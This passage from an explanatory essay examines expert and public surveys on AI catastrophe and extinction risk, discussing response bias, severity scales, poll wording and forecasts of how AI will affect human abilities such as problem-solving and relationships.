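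The experts rated dangerous capabilities the most probable of the four risks and weapons the most concerning. They rated competition the least probable, but estimated that safeguards would lower its probability by about ten percentage points, as large a reduction as for any other risk. A government deciding where its effort would do the most good might therefore start with competition, although the experts did not estimate what the safeguards would cost.

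These rankings are somewhat uncertain. The uncertainty ranges for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. Experts also estimated harm only for risks within their expertise, but chose their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity.

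The panel's average severity scores are also a poor substitute for expected loss, because one extra point on the five-point scale can mean thousands of times as many deaths. The scale counts up to 99 casualties as "substantial" harm, up to a million deaths as "severe" and more than that as "catastrophic". False information scored 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, almost a tie, but the experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

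The panel's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a market crash could cause without killing anyone. None of these figures is therefore a probability of extinction. The experts gave each of 18 risks, considered separately, at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of them would. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, however, reports the result as a single 10% chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm.

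### Who answers

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Researchers who find talk of extinction silly may have ignored the invitation. A commenter raised this objection to the previous round, Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which had a response rate of 15%.

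If half of the respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only a fifth of the non-respondents would have, the true share among everyone invited would be 23%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differ this much. The survey could also have erred the other way, understating the share. AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample, so their staff are probably underrepresented. In the 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies.

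Samples that people choose to join can be much less representative. At a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience gave catastrophe an average probability of 50.5% before the event began, three times the researchers' figure from 2023. The organizers had changed the question slightly, but people who spend an evening on the subject are also more likely to be worried about it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The organization behind the interviews found participants through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

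The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the break-in at Hugging Face. A more recent survey by the news site Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October 2026, reached only 103 researchers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both can be right, because the second figure also includes people who want to stop. With so few respondents, the 40% could be off by about ten points in either direction by chance alone.

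In the Cybernews survey, 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term, and 29% expected it to be bad. A person can hold both views, since even a one-in-fifty danger can be plausible. Most respondents thought the main risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. About 6% said superintelligence already exists, so at least some of them must use the word for something much weaker than what Bostrom describes.

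### What the public fears

Americans are more willing than researchers to say that AI is likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a poll of 1,770 adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. In that poll, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. A researcher who gave the median answer of 10% presumably would not have called it likely. The poll also found that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control, so at least one in ten thought this was likely but did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity.

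Even if most people think extinction is likely, they may not rank it first among AI's dangers. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study worried more about present risks than about extinction, according to the University of Zurich. The fear also doesn't keep people from using AI. In the YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

Other polls combine answers in ways that obscure the ranking. NDTV cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That 83% would include both people who want audits of hiring software and people who want a worldwide pause. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk in a poll published in September, after a series of warnings from people in the industry.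 People can see a moderate risk of something they think unlikely, so this result isn't evidence of a rise from 53%.

Surveys of the public can also give different results on nearly the same question. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when a similar question was asked from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' figure was almost the same, at 57.5%, but the public's was 42%. This gap is more likely due to differences in the respondents or the answer options than to the public growing more hopeful in a year, which would be surprising given the warnings and incidents.

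When a majority of voters fear AI, a democratic government has a reason to respond, even if it thinks they are mistaken. But their fear is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. If a thousand people judged a yes-or-no question independently and each had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But most people learn about superintelligence from the same few news stories, so a thousand answers may contain little more information than one. Nobody knows whether each person's chance of being right is above 50% either, because no one has been able to check such judgements.

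Experts know more about how the systems work, and researchers can check some of their shorter forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, which suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. In late spring, the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article that draws on this panel concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high. Skill at predicting the next eight months of software tests may not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe.

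### What people expect AI to do to human abilities

The institute's panel also considered whether AI will make people better or worse at things they value being able to do, which is part of the question about self-conception. It compared AI experts with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Expected effect of AI on people | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
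|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Among experts, 58.3% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. The public was almost evenly divided, with 36.9% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse.

Experts and the public agree that AI will harm relationships but disagree about whether it will harm thinking. In laboratory experiments, people who had read about AI put more weight on love and relationships as part of being human. If both results hold up, people may come to define themselves by their capacity for relationships, the ability they most expect AI to damage.

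However, "better at solving problems" is ambiguous. A student with a calculator can do harder sums than before, but may do worse without it. An expert who pictures her with the calculator and a parent who pictures her without it could give opposite answers while expecting the same future. The parent's interpretation is closer to Eisikovits's worry that people will lose their judgement for lack of practice.

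The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. The scale measures how much a development changes society, so a docile machine that cured every disease might reach level 10 without changing how people view their own worth.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues) comes closer to the question of purpose. One risk on its list is a loss of human agency that could leave people less able to shape a fulfilling life. Another is the devaluation of human effort when AI reproduces human creativity. The experts gave each at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But these categories combine different kinds of loss. One illustrator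 may lose her income to AI, while another keeps hers but no longer sees the point of drawing. Devaluation of effort covers both, but only the first loss would appear in an estimate of financial damage.
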